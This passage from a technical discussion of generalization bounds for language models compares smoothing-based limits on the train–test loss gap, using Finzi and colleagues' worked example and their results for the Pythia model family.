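This bound requires a known B, which smoothing provides for language models, so it is consistent with the impossibility of certifying a proxy from data. Because t < 1/B, the first term is at least κB, so a huge loss absent from the sample would still enlarge the bound.

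After smoothing, the limit on the gap is

κ·ln V + Σ√κ + √(2κ),

plus the increase in training loss from storing the weights at low precision. Here Σ denotes the loss variation, which is at most twice the root-mean-square of ℓᵢ − yᵢ. The main change is that ln V now multiplies κ instead of √κ.

In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, V is 50,000 and the model has one three-bit parameter for every 20 training tokens. They round κ to 1/9 and take Σ = 0.1. The table compares the limits on the gap for these values, including smoothing but excluding the loss from reduced precision, which they put at about 0.1 nats.

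| Method | Gap, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Range, α = 0.01 | 3.64 |
| Range, α = 0.1 | 3.17 |
| Range, best α (0.24) | 3.10 |
| Observed variation, formula as printed | 1.71 |
| Observed variation, exact smoothing cost | 1.60 |

With a training loss of about 2 nats, replacing the range with the observed variation lowers the certified risk from about 5.2 to 3.8 nats, once we include the loss from reduced precision. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats.

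The last row comes from calculating the smoothing cost exactly. Finzi and colleagues call their √(2κ) term pessimistic and suggest that a more sophisticated method could remove it. But their own choice of α = κ/(1 + κ) already gives a cost of

(1 + κ)·ln(1 + κ) + κ·ln(1/κ),

which is 0.36 instead of 0.47 at κ = 1/9 and shrinks almost as fast as κ.

They also calculated the bound for Pythia, a family of open language models, using four bits per parameter. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly. The loss variation for a model with N parameters was approximately 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which falls from 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. This lowers the term Σ√κ from 0.28 to 0.12 nats, while the term κ·ln V remains at about 1.5 nats.

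The constant 0.27 in this fit is higher than the 0.1 in the worked example. The 0.27 probably reflects the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, so a term of order √κ would remain even if the effect of smoothing were calculated exactly. If this term is 0.27√κ, it exceeds κ·ln V only when κ is below about 0.0006. For the Pythia models, κ is 0.14, so the vocabulary size still affects the bound much more than the observed variation does.
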